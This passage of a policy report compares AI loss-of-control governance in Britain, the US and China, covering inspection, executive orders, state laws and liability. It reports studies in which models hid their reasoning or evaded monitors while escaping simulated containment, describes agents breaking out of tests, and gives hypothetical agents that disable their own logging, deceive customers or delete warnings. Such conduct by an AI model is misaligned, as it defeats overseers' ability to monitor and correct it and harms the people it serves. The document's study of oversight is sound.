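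### Growing difficulty in monitoring AI systems

Much of the institute's recent work concerns oversight, the practical side of keeping control. Its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, summarises a study based partly on 25 interviews with experts. The study divides oversight into auditing a model for worrying tendencies before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. All three become more important as people give AI longer tasks and check fewer of the steps.

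In December 2026 the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that oversight was getting harder. Many advanced models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text, or have another model read it, to catch bad intentions early. The institute found that the newest models increasingly solve hard problems without writing the reasoning down. They were also better at controlling what their written reasoning revealed when testers asked them to. In another test, researchers told models to break out of weak simulated containment while a monitor watched only their actions, and recent models got past the monitor more often than older ones. The institute concluded that other methods can't yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

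The models in these tests were following instructions, so the results do not show that they would hide their reasoning or escape on their own initiative. The results still weaken the case for governing loss of control through inspection. An inspector can check that a company has a monitor, but the monitor is less useful if the model can do its most important reasoning without the monitor detecting it. The AI Security Institute is unusually well placed to notice this problem and can warn ministers and developers, but it cannot order a developer to delay a release until monitoring improves.

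### Access by agreement

The institute can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to parliament on 12 October 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that the government had worked for several weeks with the companies and the American government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release (Narayan, 2026). The discussions ran from a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland to the United Nations General Assembly in New York. They succeeded, and the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

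A regulator with a legal right to inspect would not normally depend on events such as the royal reception to keep its access. The institute also has an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies it examines, because a developer that dislikes its findings could offer less access next time. There is no public evidence that this incentive has softened any result, but it could.

In November 2026 MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the same criticism more formally. Their report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), praises the institute's research but points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The committee identified ten gaps in British policy. Several directly concern loss of control: Britain has no statutory right of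 access to models, no adequate controls on models that companies use internally, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to halt a deployment. It also has no definition of how much risk is acceptable. The committee thinks government should decide this and answer to parliament for the decision.

The committee based these conclusions on an argument about growth. It cites an estimate that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argues that people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it. AI agents that broke out of tests and got into government systems had damaged that trust. The committee's remedy includes a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. Politicians who want AI to spread can therefore support strict rules for models if they believe accidents would slow adoption. A weakness of this argument is that it gives less reason to look for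 misalignment nobody has noticed than to act on failures the public hears about.

### The missing frontier AI law and the cyber bill

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which lists a government's planned laws, repeated the aim in vaguer terms. No such bill followed, and when the committee reported on 18 November 2026, Britain still had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models.

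Politics explains part of the delay. Andy Burnham's new government broke up DSIT in July 2026, and *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported that peers were pressing the government to clarify its AI strategy and funding. In early October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described ministers as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. A month earlier, ministers had been considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026).

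On 12 October the government announced that it would consider using an infrastructure law, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from new AI risks. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) lists loss of control among these risks and describes it as autonomous AI systems evading human oversight. Officials would also study how organisations could report near misses. Near-miss reporting would improve on a rule that applies only after serious damage, because an agent's failed attempt to disable its monitoring is still important information.

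A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that it is meant to help officials understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, and that further regulations and industry consultation would follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause much more broadly. On this reading, if an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, wherever it is based. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems, require it to test its models, and penalise it for refusing.

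If Smith is right, infrastructure law could reach further than it does in the Netherlands, where the duty of care falls on the organisation that uses the model. A British regulator could also reach the developer, who knows how the model was trained and can change it. But the law would cover the developer because an essential service depends on its model, so a developer might have no duties for a new model that has no such customers yet. The agents that broke out of their tests in 2026 were at that stage. The power might extend to all the models of a company that already supplies a hospital or a power station, but the later regulations would have to make that clear.

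Smith objects that the government introduced such wide powers late, with little time for parliament to examine them, and that Britain depends on American and Chinese models. She cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. Delays are harmful, particularly when defenders need the best models to find security holes. But Britain has no binding law on frontier models, so such a law can't have caused the delays there. As a rough upper guess, the EU's additional rules might account for the difference of four percentage points.

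### The government's reasons for relying on expertise

Narayan gave the fullest defence of the British approach in a speech at Imperial College London, also on 12 October, titled *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He recalled that parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories, but that they achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. In 1833 it created a factory inspectorate, initially with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that governments need institutions with deep expertise as well as new laws. He added that Britain can't solve the problem alone because openly distributed models cross borders, and that it would make AI a central subject of its 2027 G20 presidency.

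He promised legislation "wherever necessary", and the government had already banned the use of AI to create intimate images of people without their consent. For the most dangerous systems, though, he relied on an appeal to the companies: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." The government was also planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm, and extending a programme that had used AI to find and address 1,352 weaknesses in the software of 18 departments. Both measures should limit the damage if an agent gets out of control, whoever made it, but neither requires developers to find out whether their agents are likely to do so.

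Loss of control therefore remains only a named risk in Britain. Ministers mention it often and employ some of the world's best specialists to study it, but no British law gives developers a specific duty to assess or prevent it, and the institute has no compliance to check. The EU imposes such a duty but has fewer experts to enforce it. Narayan's own example, the Factory Act of 1833, suggests that Britain needs both the experts and the legal duty, because the Act gave its four inspectors a legal right to enter the mills.

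The government has one good practical reason for caution. Mill owners could not easily move their mills abroad, whereas the leading AI developers are already abroad and show the institute their unreleased models voluntarily. If Britain passed an inspection law, a company could release its models there later or share only what the law required. Because Britain has a small share of the market, the institute may for now learn more through informal access than it would through a legal right to inspect. This arrangement is weakest in the most important case, when the institute finds a serious problem and the developer wants to release the model anyway.

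## The United States: infrastructure in federal strategy, products in court, frontier models in state law

Most of the companies that show Britain their unreleased models are American, so the United States is better placed than any other country to give them legal duties. Since January 2025 the federal government has mostly moved away from doing so. It treats AI mainly as infrastructure that the country must build before China does, and it relies on the companies to police themselves. Judges have begun to treat chatbots as products, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models. The federal government therefore names loss of control as a risk but does not govern it, while California has cautiously begun to.

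### Executive Order 14110 and its revocation

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. An executive order directs federal agencies and can bind companies only where Congress has given the president that authority. For that authority, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government demand information from industry for national defence.

The order's central term, "dual-use foundation model", meant a large model that suits many purposes and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The definition's three examples were helping non-experts to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. The last example made loss of control part of the definition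 almost two years before the EU's Code of Practice appeared.

The reporting rules applied at first to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and to computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach the threshold for models in about eleven and a half days:

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds.

Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, how they protected the finished model, and the results of their safety tests, including any tests of whether it could copy itself. They did not have to fix the problems they found, so a company that caught its model deceiving its monitors could report this and still release the model. Even so, identifiable companies had to report to a federal agency when they met set conditions, and federal policy has not come as close to governing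 loss of control since. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finalized it when the administration changed.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) told agencies to review what they had done under it. That December, a further order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry". In Entman's terms, regulation had become the problem and its removal the remedy. But the Republican Party had promised to repeal Biden's order during the 2024 campaign, before the new officials had written any AI strategy. The change of government probably explains both the new description of AI and the loss of the duty.

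### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

The new strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*, has three pillars: faster innovation, American AI infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. A later White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), summed up the plan as a call to remove "onerous regulations".

The infrastructure chapter is the most concrete. It proposes faster environmental permits and the use of federal land for data centres, chip factories and power plants. It also covers a stronger electricity grid, training for electricians and other technicians, and high-security data centres for the military and intelligence services. An order from the same month, reproduced on Ballotpedia's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) page, begins by calling AI "foundational". The order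 calls for American companies to offer allies complete packages of chips, cloud services, data systems, models and applications.

The plan's innovation chapter also addresses misbehaving models. It notes that developers often can't explain why a model produced a given output, which makes the model's behaviour hard to predict. The plan proposes a research programme on interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), methods of control, and resistance to attack. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, would lead it. The plan also calls for federal agencies to publish guidance on evaluating AI systems, and suggests that regulators might in time use such evaluations when applying existing law.

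The plan supports this research because unpredictable AI is difficult to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. That is a good reason, and it leads to some of the same experiments that people worried about loss of control would want. But it treats misalignment as an obstacle to adoption, to be solved by giving buyers better technology. The plan does not require developers to use the results or to tell anyone if their models evade monitoring. It shows that an infrastructure strategy can identify misalignment as a risk, although this one does not govern it.

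A month earlier the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Biden's government had founded the institute in 2023 within NIST, the federal standards agency. Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation. The centre would keep testing models under voluntary agreements, concentrating on "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Loss of control was difficult to demonstrate in 2025, but much less difficult after AI agents repeatedly broke out of tests in 2026.

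### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The administration continued this approach in June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), another executive order, opens by crediting American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to adopt "overly burdensome regulation". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a fact sheet from the same month, highlights private investment in "American AI infrastructure" and agreements to put eight companies' AI on the military's classified networks.

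The federal government did have power over the developers. That same month it imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to switch off two of its models. Officials could act within days once they treated a model as a strategic asset that might reach the wrong people, but they had no comparable power over a model that might misbehave when used by permitted users.

The break-ins by AI agents that summer created pressure for something more. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

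- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and "alignment" during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

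On paper, this covers misalignment better than much of the EU's AI Act. The companies promised to watch for misalignment by name, including during training, when the Act's coverage is most open to dispute. It also suits how a model might go wrong. If an agent found a way to switch off its own logging during a test, the first layer should detect it, and the later layers should reveal whether the company ignored the warning.

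The accord is weak because nobody can enforce it. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball notes that Trump's list of agencies that would deal with misuse included the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the Federal Trade Commission. The Commission polices deceptive business practices, so it would be the natural agency to pursue a company that boasted of an audit and then ignored it. The three agencies Trump named mostly pursue people who do harm on purpose.

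In December the companies agreed that each would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will "aim" to have held a meeting of its board committee by then. The companies have set no date for finishing an audit. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who normally deals with foreign threats, heads the task force that negotiated the dates.

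The auditors' independence is also uncertain. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai, who heads an assessment firm, identifies a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would profit from a stricter rule, but the concern is reasonable because each company chooses and pays its own auditor. Banks and listed companies also pay their auditors, but unlike AI auditors, financial auditors follow legally binding standards and can lose their licences.

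### "Super Intelligence" as a new name for AI

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI". Because the order changed the label without changing the law, it is close to an experiment on the effect of names.

*Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains the order's limits. Agencies must use the new term in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old one, and companies' duties do not change. The order takes its definition of Super Intelligence from the existing statutory definition of AI, so the term covers even a simple program that predicts late trains.

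A second part of the order could matter more. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition of AI, which would take effect only if Congress adopted it. The present definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". That wording is a poor fit for an agent that has learned an aim its developers never intended. The EU's definition fits such an agent better because it allows for objectives that are "explicit or implicit". A new American definition could also allow for implicit objectives, or it could just describe AI in more flattering terms.

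The main purpose of the new name, "superintelligence", seems to have been flattery. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the White House's explanation that the name better captures the technology's "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities". AI researchers generally use the term for a hypothetical system that surpasses people at almost everything, and many use it when warning about loss of control. Trump acknowledged in December that the technology "might be too super" at times and called for a little care.

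Agencies mix the two terms. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence" for science, but half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, expects Congress to reserve the new term for models that have reached or nearly reached superintelligence. Wiley warns that federal terms could diverge from those in state laws and international standards, which would inconvenience companies that must comply with all of them. So far, the rebranding has affected paperwork more than how the government treats any risk.

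### Chatbots as products in court

American product liability law lets an injured person claim compensation from a manufacturer for a defective product, often without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Lawyers therefore argue about whether software is a product. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, defines products mainly as tangible goods but includes other things that are distributed and used in a similar way. One example is electricity, which American courts sometimes treat as a product and which is also the standard comparison for AI as infrastructure.

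In older cases, courts treated some kinds of information as products and others not. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished them from aeronautical charts, which earlier courts had treated as products because pilots use them much as they use a compass. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another appeals court considered an algorithm that helped New Jersey judges decide whom to release before trial. A released man was accused of murder, and the victim's mother sued. The court held that the algorithm was not a product under New Jersey law, partly because it supplied information and recommendations.

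The best-known ruling on a chatbot came in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its chatbots, died by suicide. Judge Anne Conway, in Florida, allowed her product liability claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the app's design, such as the failure to check users' ages, rather than ideas the chatbot expressed. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The ruling only let the case continue, and Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with the family in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

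Conway's distinction is helpful for addressing misalignment. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on users' approval ratings, and it learns to agree with whatever people believe. It agrees with a frightened man's delusion that his neighbours are poisoning him, and he attacks them. A lawyer who sues over that one statement has the same difficulty as the readers of the mushroom book. If she sues over the training method instead, she can argue that a reasonable alternative, such as training the model to question delusions, would have prevented the injury, which is the test many American courts use for defective design. Product law can therefore apply to misaligned behaviour not specifically covered by any statute, provided somebody has been hurt and can trace the injury to the design.

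Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, want to end the dispute over classification by declaring AI systems to be products under federal law. Under their AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025, developers could be liable for defective design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about the product. Companies that use a system could be liable if they substantially modified or deliberately misused it. Injured people, state attorneys general and the federal attorney general could all sue. Congress has not passed the bill. It would make lawsuits easier to bring, but it would not require models to be inspected before release, a step Europe requires for some products.

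Eight state attorneys general, the states' chief lawyers, sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida had done so in June (Tech Policy Press, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to their complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young users. An attorney general can sue on behalf of the public and ask a court to change a company's conduct, so the states don't need to wait for each injured family to sue.

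Such suits work best for injuries to identifiable people. They work much less well for slow, widely shared harms. A translator whose income falls as thousands of businesses adopt AI, for example, has no defective product to sue over. Lawsuits also give too little protection against catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Once the possible damage exceeds that amount, the threat of a lawsuit no longer grows with the danger.

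Product law also fits poorly when a model escapes during a test, because nobody has sold it, so lawyers have to use other kinds of law. Duball describes a class action over OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face that relies on a Californian statute against unauthorised access to computers. The plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy does not excuse the company. California already had a law on this point. Since January 2026, AB 316 has barred companies from using the defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. This removes the excuse that worried Gori about European product liability, but a plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case.

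The prospect of liability already affects what companies tell investors. In the prospectus for its share sale, quoted by Duball, Anthropic warned that "errors, misalignment, or security exploits" could have real-world consequences. Securities law requires companies to disclose serious risks to their business, but it protects shareholders, and a company that has properly warned them has met that law's requirements.

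### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, regulates frontier models rather than particular uses or injuries. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to "large" developers of these models, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

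The law's main concern is catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage to property. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
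- evade the control of its developer or user

The second and third describe an agent. The second covers a model that, with nobody directing it, does something that would be a crime if a human did it. This test depends only on what the model did and who was supervising it, so lawmakers did not need a theory of machine minds.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The developer must also send summaries of its assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. These requirements address the gap that European law leaves for internal use. It is unusual for a statute to require a company to consider what an unreleased model might do internally.

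The reporting rules cover less than their headings suggest. Loss of control is one of the law's "critical safety incidents", as Stix and colleagues note, but developers have to report it only when it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer counts even if nobody is hurt, provided the model subverts the developer's controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it does not count. If an agent leaves its test environment and copies files from another company's server, without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer, the developer probably has nothing to report under these definitions. The rules therefore differ less from the EU's reporting rules than the words "loss of control" imply, and the disruption at RubyGems might well not have been reportable under either.

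When an incident qualifies, the developer has 15 days to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if it poses an imminent danger to life. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer with $20 billion in worldwide revenue could be fined $600 million under the EU's rules for models, so the Californian penalty alone will do little to deter it. Bad publicity and a court case may be stronger deterrents. The attorney general can also combine several laws, as California's separate suit over the Hugging Face break-in suggests.

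SB 53 barely meets the test for a governed risk. It places a duty on large developers, triggered by the size of the model and the company, and state authorities receive reports and can go to court. But each developer writes its own framework, much as under the EU's Code of Practice, and no California official has to approve it or inspect the model.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, defines loss of control much more broadly than SB 53. The definition, quoted by Stix and colleagues, includes an AI system that acts "contrary to its instruction", works beyond its intended scope, pursues different goals from those its designers intended, or subverts shutdown. The household assistant that cancels the home insurance to save money would arguably meet this definition, but would fall far short of the one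 in SB 53. The Energy Department would evaluate how likely such events are. The broad definition suits a programme that looks for early signs of trouble, but it would produce a great many trivial reports if every instance had to be reported by law.

### New York, Illinois and the federal response

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the version legislators passed in June 2025, a reportable "safety incident" could include a model autonomously behaving in ways no user had requested, if this gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That version also barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December only after agreeing on changes that brought it much closer to California's and removed the ban on release.

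The final version still improves on SB 53 in some respects. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A permanent office can build expertise and notice inconsistencies in a company's reports, which an emergency agency with many other tasks might not.

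Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further in checking developers. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The White House accord also relies on independent audits, but under SB 315 a developer who skips one will break the law. Despite its weakness, the accord may help here, because companies will have had a year to learn what a useful audit of a model involves.

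These three laws are not typical of how states think about AI. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) studied the 18 published reports of state AI committees, which advise legislators and governors. They scored how deeply each report discussed benefits and risks in different sectors, and compared the risks with a large catalogue drawn from research. The committees consistently gave more attention to benefits than to risks, which they often discussed briefly and vaguely. Duball finds that most state legislation concerns chatbots and automated decisions about people. The frontier laws came from a few large states, including the one where most of the leading developers are based.

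The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. Congress rejected a ten-year moratorium on such regulation in 2025, so in December of that year Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House says that complying with many inconsistent laws is too costly. That objection has some merit, but it is weaker for frontier developers, because the three frontier-model laws cover only a handful of very large companies and are similar enough that one safety framework could probably satisfy them all.

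### Google's two categories of harm

In June 2026, Google proposed a national arrangement that would make a similar division of work official. According to *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (Gondwe, 2026), the company sorts harms into two categories. Exceptional dangers from frontier models, such as serious cyberattacks and biological weapons, would go to a new Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO), which would set standards and oversee audits before release. Industry would fund FARO, a federal agency would supervise it, and company representatives and independent members would govern it together. For familiar harms, such as discrimination by a hiring tool, Google would generally rely on existing laws, with updates when specific problems appeared.

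Gondwe, a media scholar, objects that this classification makes some harms hard to see. Existing laws usually require a particular act, an injured person and a responsible institution. A local newspaper may lose its readers because chatbots summarise its reporting, even if no chatbot copies an article. Managers may use AI to rank applicants, assign shifts and recommend dismissals, and each decision may be lawful even though together they shift power away from workers. Gondwe also distrusts Google's comparison of a larger electricity grid to the interstate highways, because it presents the company's business needs as a national project.

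The criticism is strong for systemic risk in the ordinary sense, most of which falls in the company's second category. It is weaker against the case for a specialist regulator, because loss of control requires expertise that an employment tribunal lacks, and FARO's audits before release would be stricter than anything in federal law. Gondwe's better argument against FARO is about its independence. Google wants FARO to weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race", which may make it hard for the regulator to delay a model on incomplete evidence. Gondwe would give FARO a board with a public-interest majority and funding that the companies cannot withdraw.

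### A ban by listed traits

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar assume the opposite, that some AI systems are too dangerous to build at all. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with at least one of the "precursor" traits it lists. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Sanders has since called AI a national emergency. The bill has little chance of passing for now because Trump opposes new federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse.

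The most direct way to regulate AI as an agent is to write a law that covers any system with certain listed traits. It would apply regardless of the developer's stated purpose, the number of customers, or whether anyone had been hurt, and would include models never released outside the company. This is attractive for addressing misalignment because the law would take effect before a system became capable enough to resist correction.

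It is difficult to choose traits that identify only the dangerous systems. Reason (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, objects that the list would catch models already in use. Traits such as planning over long periods or writing software make an AI useful as well as potentially dangerous, so banning them would stop much harmless work. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, a priority for the next Congress. That target is more precise, but AI already writes much of the leading developers' code, so an inspector would have to decide when a company's ordinary use of its own tools became the forbidden activity.

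## China: AI applied across the economy, and the official lists of AI risks

A company usually needs clearance from a regulator before it can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. Neither American nor British law requires such clearance. China also has national targets for how widely people should use AI. Every September since 2024, a state standards committee has published a list of AI's dangers that includes AI escaping human control. The clearance procedure binds companies but mostly concerns what chatbots write. The targets direct officials, and the lists are not legally binding.

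### The AI Plus targets

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, told every province and ministry to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, welfare, public administration and international cooperation. *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), or the AI Plus opinions, places no direct duties on companies. It treats AI as a base for the whole economy and covers chips, electricity, data and a national network of computing centres. British ministers set a target for computing capacity, but the State Council also set targets for AI use.

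The "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents should exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The drafters didn't define this rate, and because it combines devices with agents, a province could perhaps reach it largely by counting new phones. Local governments have still taken the figure seriously. The Chongqing Municipal Government's 2025 action plan, *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案*, brought the 70 per cent target forward to 2026 and added one of 80 per cent for 2027. A companion plan for manufacturing, which CSET translated, sets a target of 1,000 industrial agents.

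The new five-year plans continue in the same direction. In October 2025 the Communist Party's recommendations for the national plan called for fully carrying out AI Plus and improving AI laws and ethical norms. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), the city's AI plan, repeats the 90 per cent target and adds a target of an AI industry worth more than 250 billion yuan. In the same sentence, it promises a basically complete system of safety governance, but without a figure.

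Safety is the last of the 14 numbered groups of measures in the AI Plus opinions. The State Council lists the risks of black-box models, hallucinations (false answers that sound confident) and algorithmic bias, and calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It wants AI to be "controllable" but doesn't mention loss of control. Under the opinions, an official in Chongqing can measure how far the city falls short of the adoption target, but has no comparable measure of whether the city's new agents behave as intended.

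The Chinese word in these passages is 安全 (*anquan*), which covers both safety from accidents and security against deliberate harm. CSET's translators chose between the two English words case by case, so an English reader may see a distinction that the drafters did not make. Britain's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute would be hard to express in Chinese. The double meaning may also make it seem natural for the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet and cybersecurity regulator, to take charge of both.

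### Rules for services offered to the public

China's main binding rules on generative AI are the Interim Measures that the CAC and six other bodies issued in July 2023. They regulate services (服务) that generate text, images or other content for the public in China. Suppose a company in Hangzhou develops a chatbot that plans holidays. The Measures don't apply while only the company's employees use it. Once the public can use it, the company takes on the legal responsibility of a producer of online content. If the chatbot writes something illegal, the company must stop it from generating that content, remove the text, correct the model (for instance by retraining it) and report to the authorities.

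The company must also carry out a **security assessment** (安全评估) and complete a **filing** (备案) if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" (舆论属性或者社会动员能力), a phrase that regulators apply broadly to public chatbots. In practice, officials can test the model and hold up the filing until they are satisfied, so it works much more like a licence than a formality, although the Chinese term literally means putting something on record.

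The assessment mainly tests the chatbot's answers. Under technical requirements from 2024, which later became a recommended national standard, the company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. The list begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to subvert the state, and continues with discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringements of people's rights and unreliable answers in specialised fields. At least 90 per cent of sampled answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 per cent of a set it ought to answer, so that a company cannot pass with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything about China.

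Since September 2025, providers have also had to label what their services generate. One label must be visible or audible to users, and another, in the file's metadata, must identify the provider. Social media platforms must check for the metadata label and mark posts that are, or may be, AI-generated.

Harmful content is clearly a governed risk in China. A public launch triggers the provider's duty, and the CAC and its local offices check compliance before and after release. The rules can also cover some misalignment. If training has taught the holiday chatbot to invent cheap flights because users like the answer, the company has to correct it.

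But suppose the chatbot becomes an agent that books hotels. It learns that it gets better ratings if it hides cancellation fees until after the booking, and it starts deleting the hotel's warning emails. All the text it writes could be legal, and the clearance procedure's 2,000 questions would probably not reveal the deletions. A consumer authority could still punish the company for misleading customers once somebody complained.

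Regulating AI as a public service is probably not the root cause of China's focus on content. Before ChatGPT existed, the CAC used filing and assessment for recommendation algorithms because its job was to supervise online information. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) identifies control over politically sensitive content as the main driver of China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. On this account, the party's priorities came first, and officials chose a classification that suited them. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's largest AI conference, finds that the authorities still concentrate on content rather than on catastrophic misuse or loss of control. It adds that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance. If that is right,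 the gaps in the official tests matter more, because companies have little reason to look for problems that the tests leave out.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, did not change this. Lawmakers added an article on AI but put it in the chapter on what the state supports and promotes. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from a Beijing AI safety organisation, explains that the article creates no new binding obligations for developers. It describes the amendment as part of a strategy of adding AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a single AI law.

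### The risk categories of Framework 2.0

The standards committee, TC260, works under the CAC. In September 2025 it and China's computer emergency response centre released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, with contributions from universities, research laboratories and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes three categories of risk:

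- inherent risks, which come from the technology itself, such as flawed algorithms and poor data
- application risks, which come from how people use it, such as deepfakes and help with weapons
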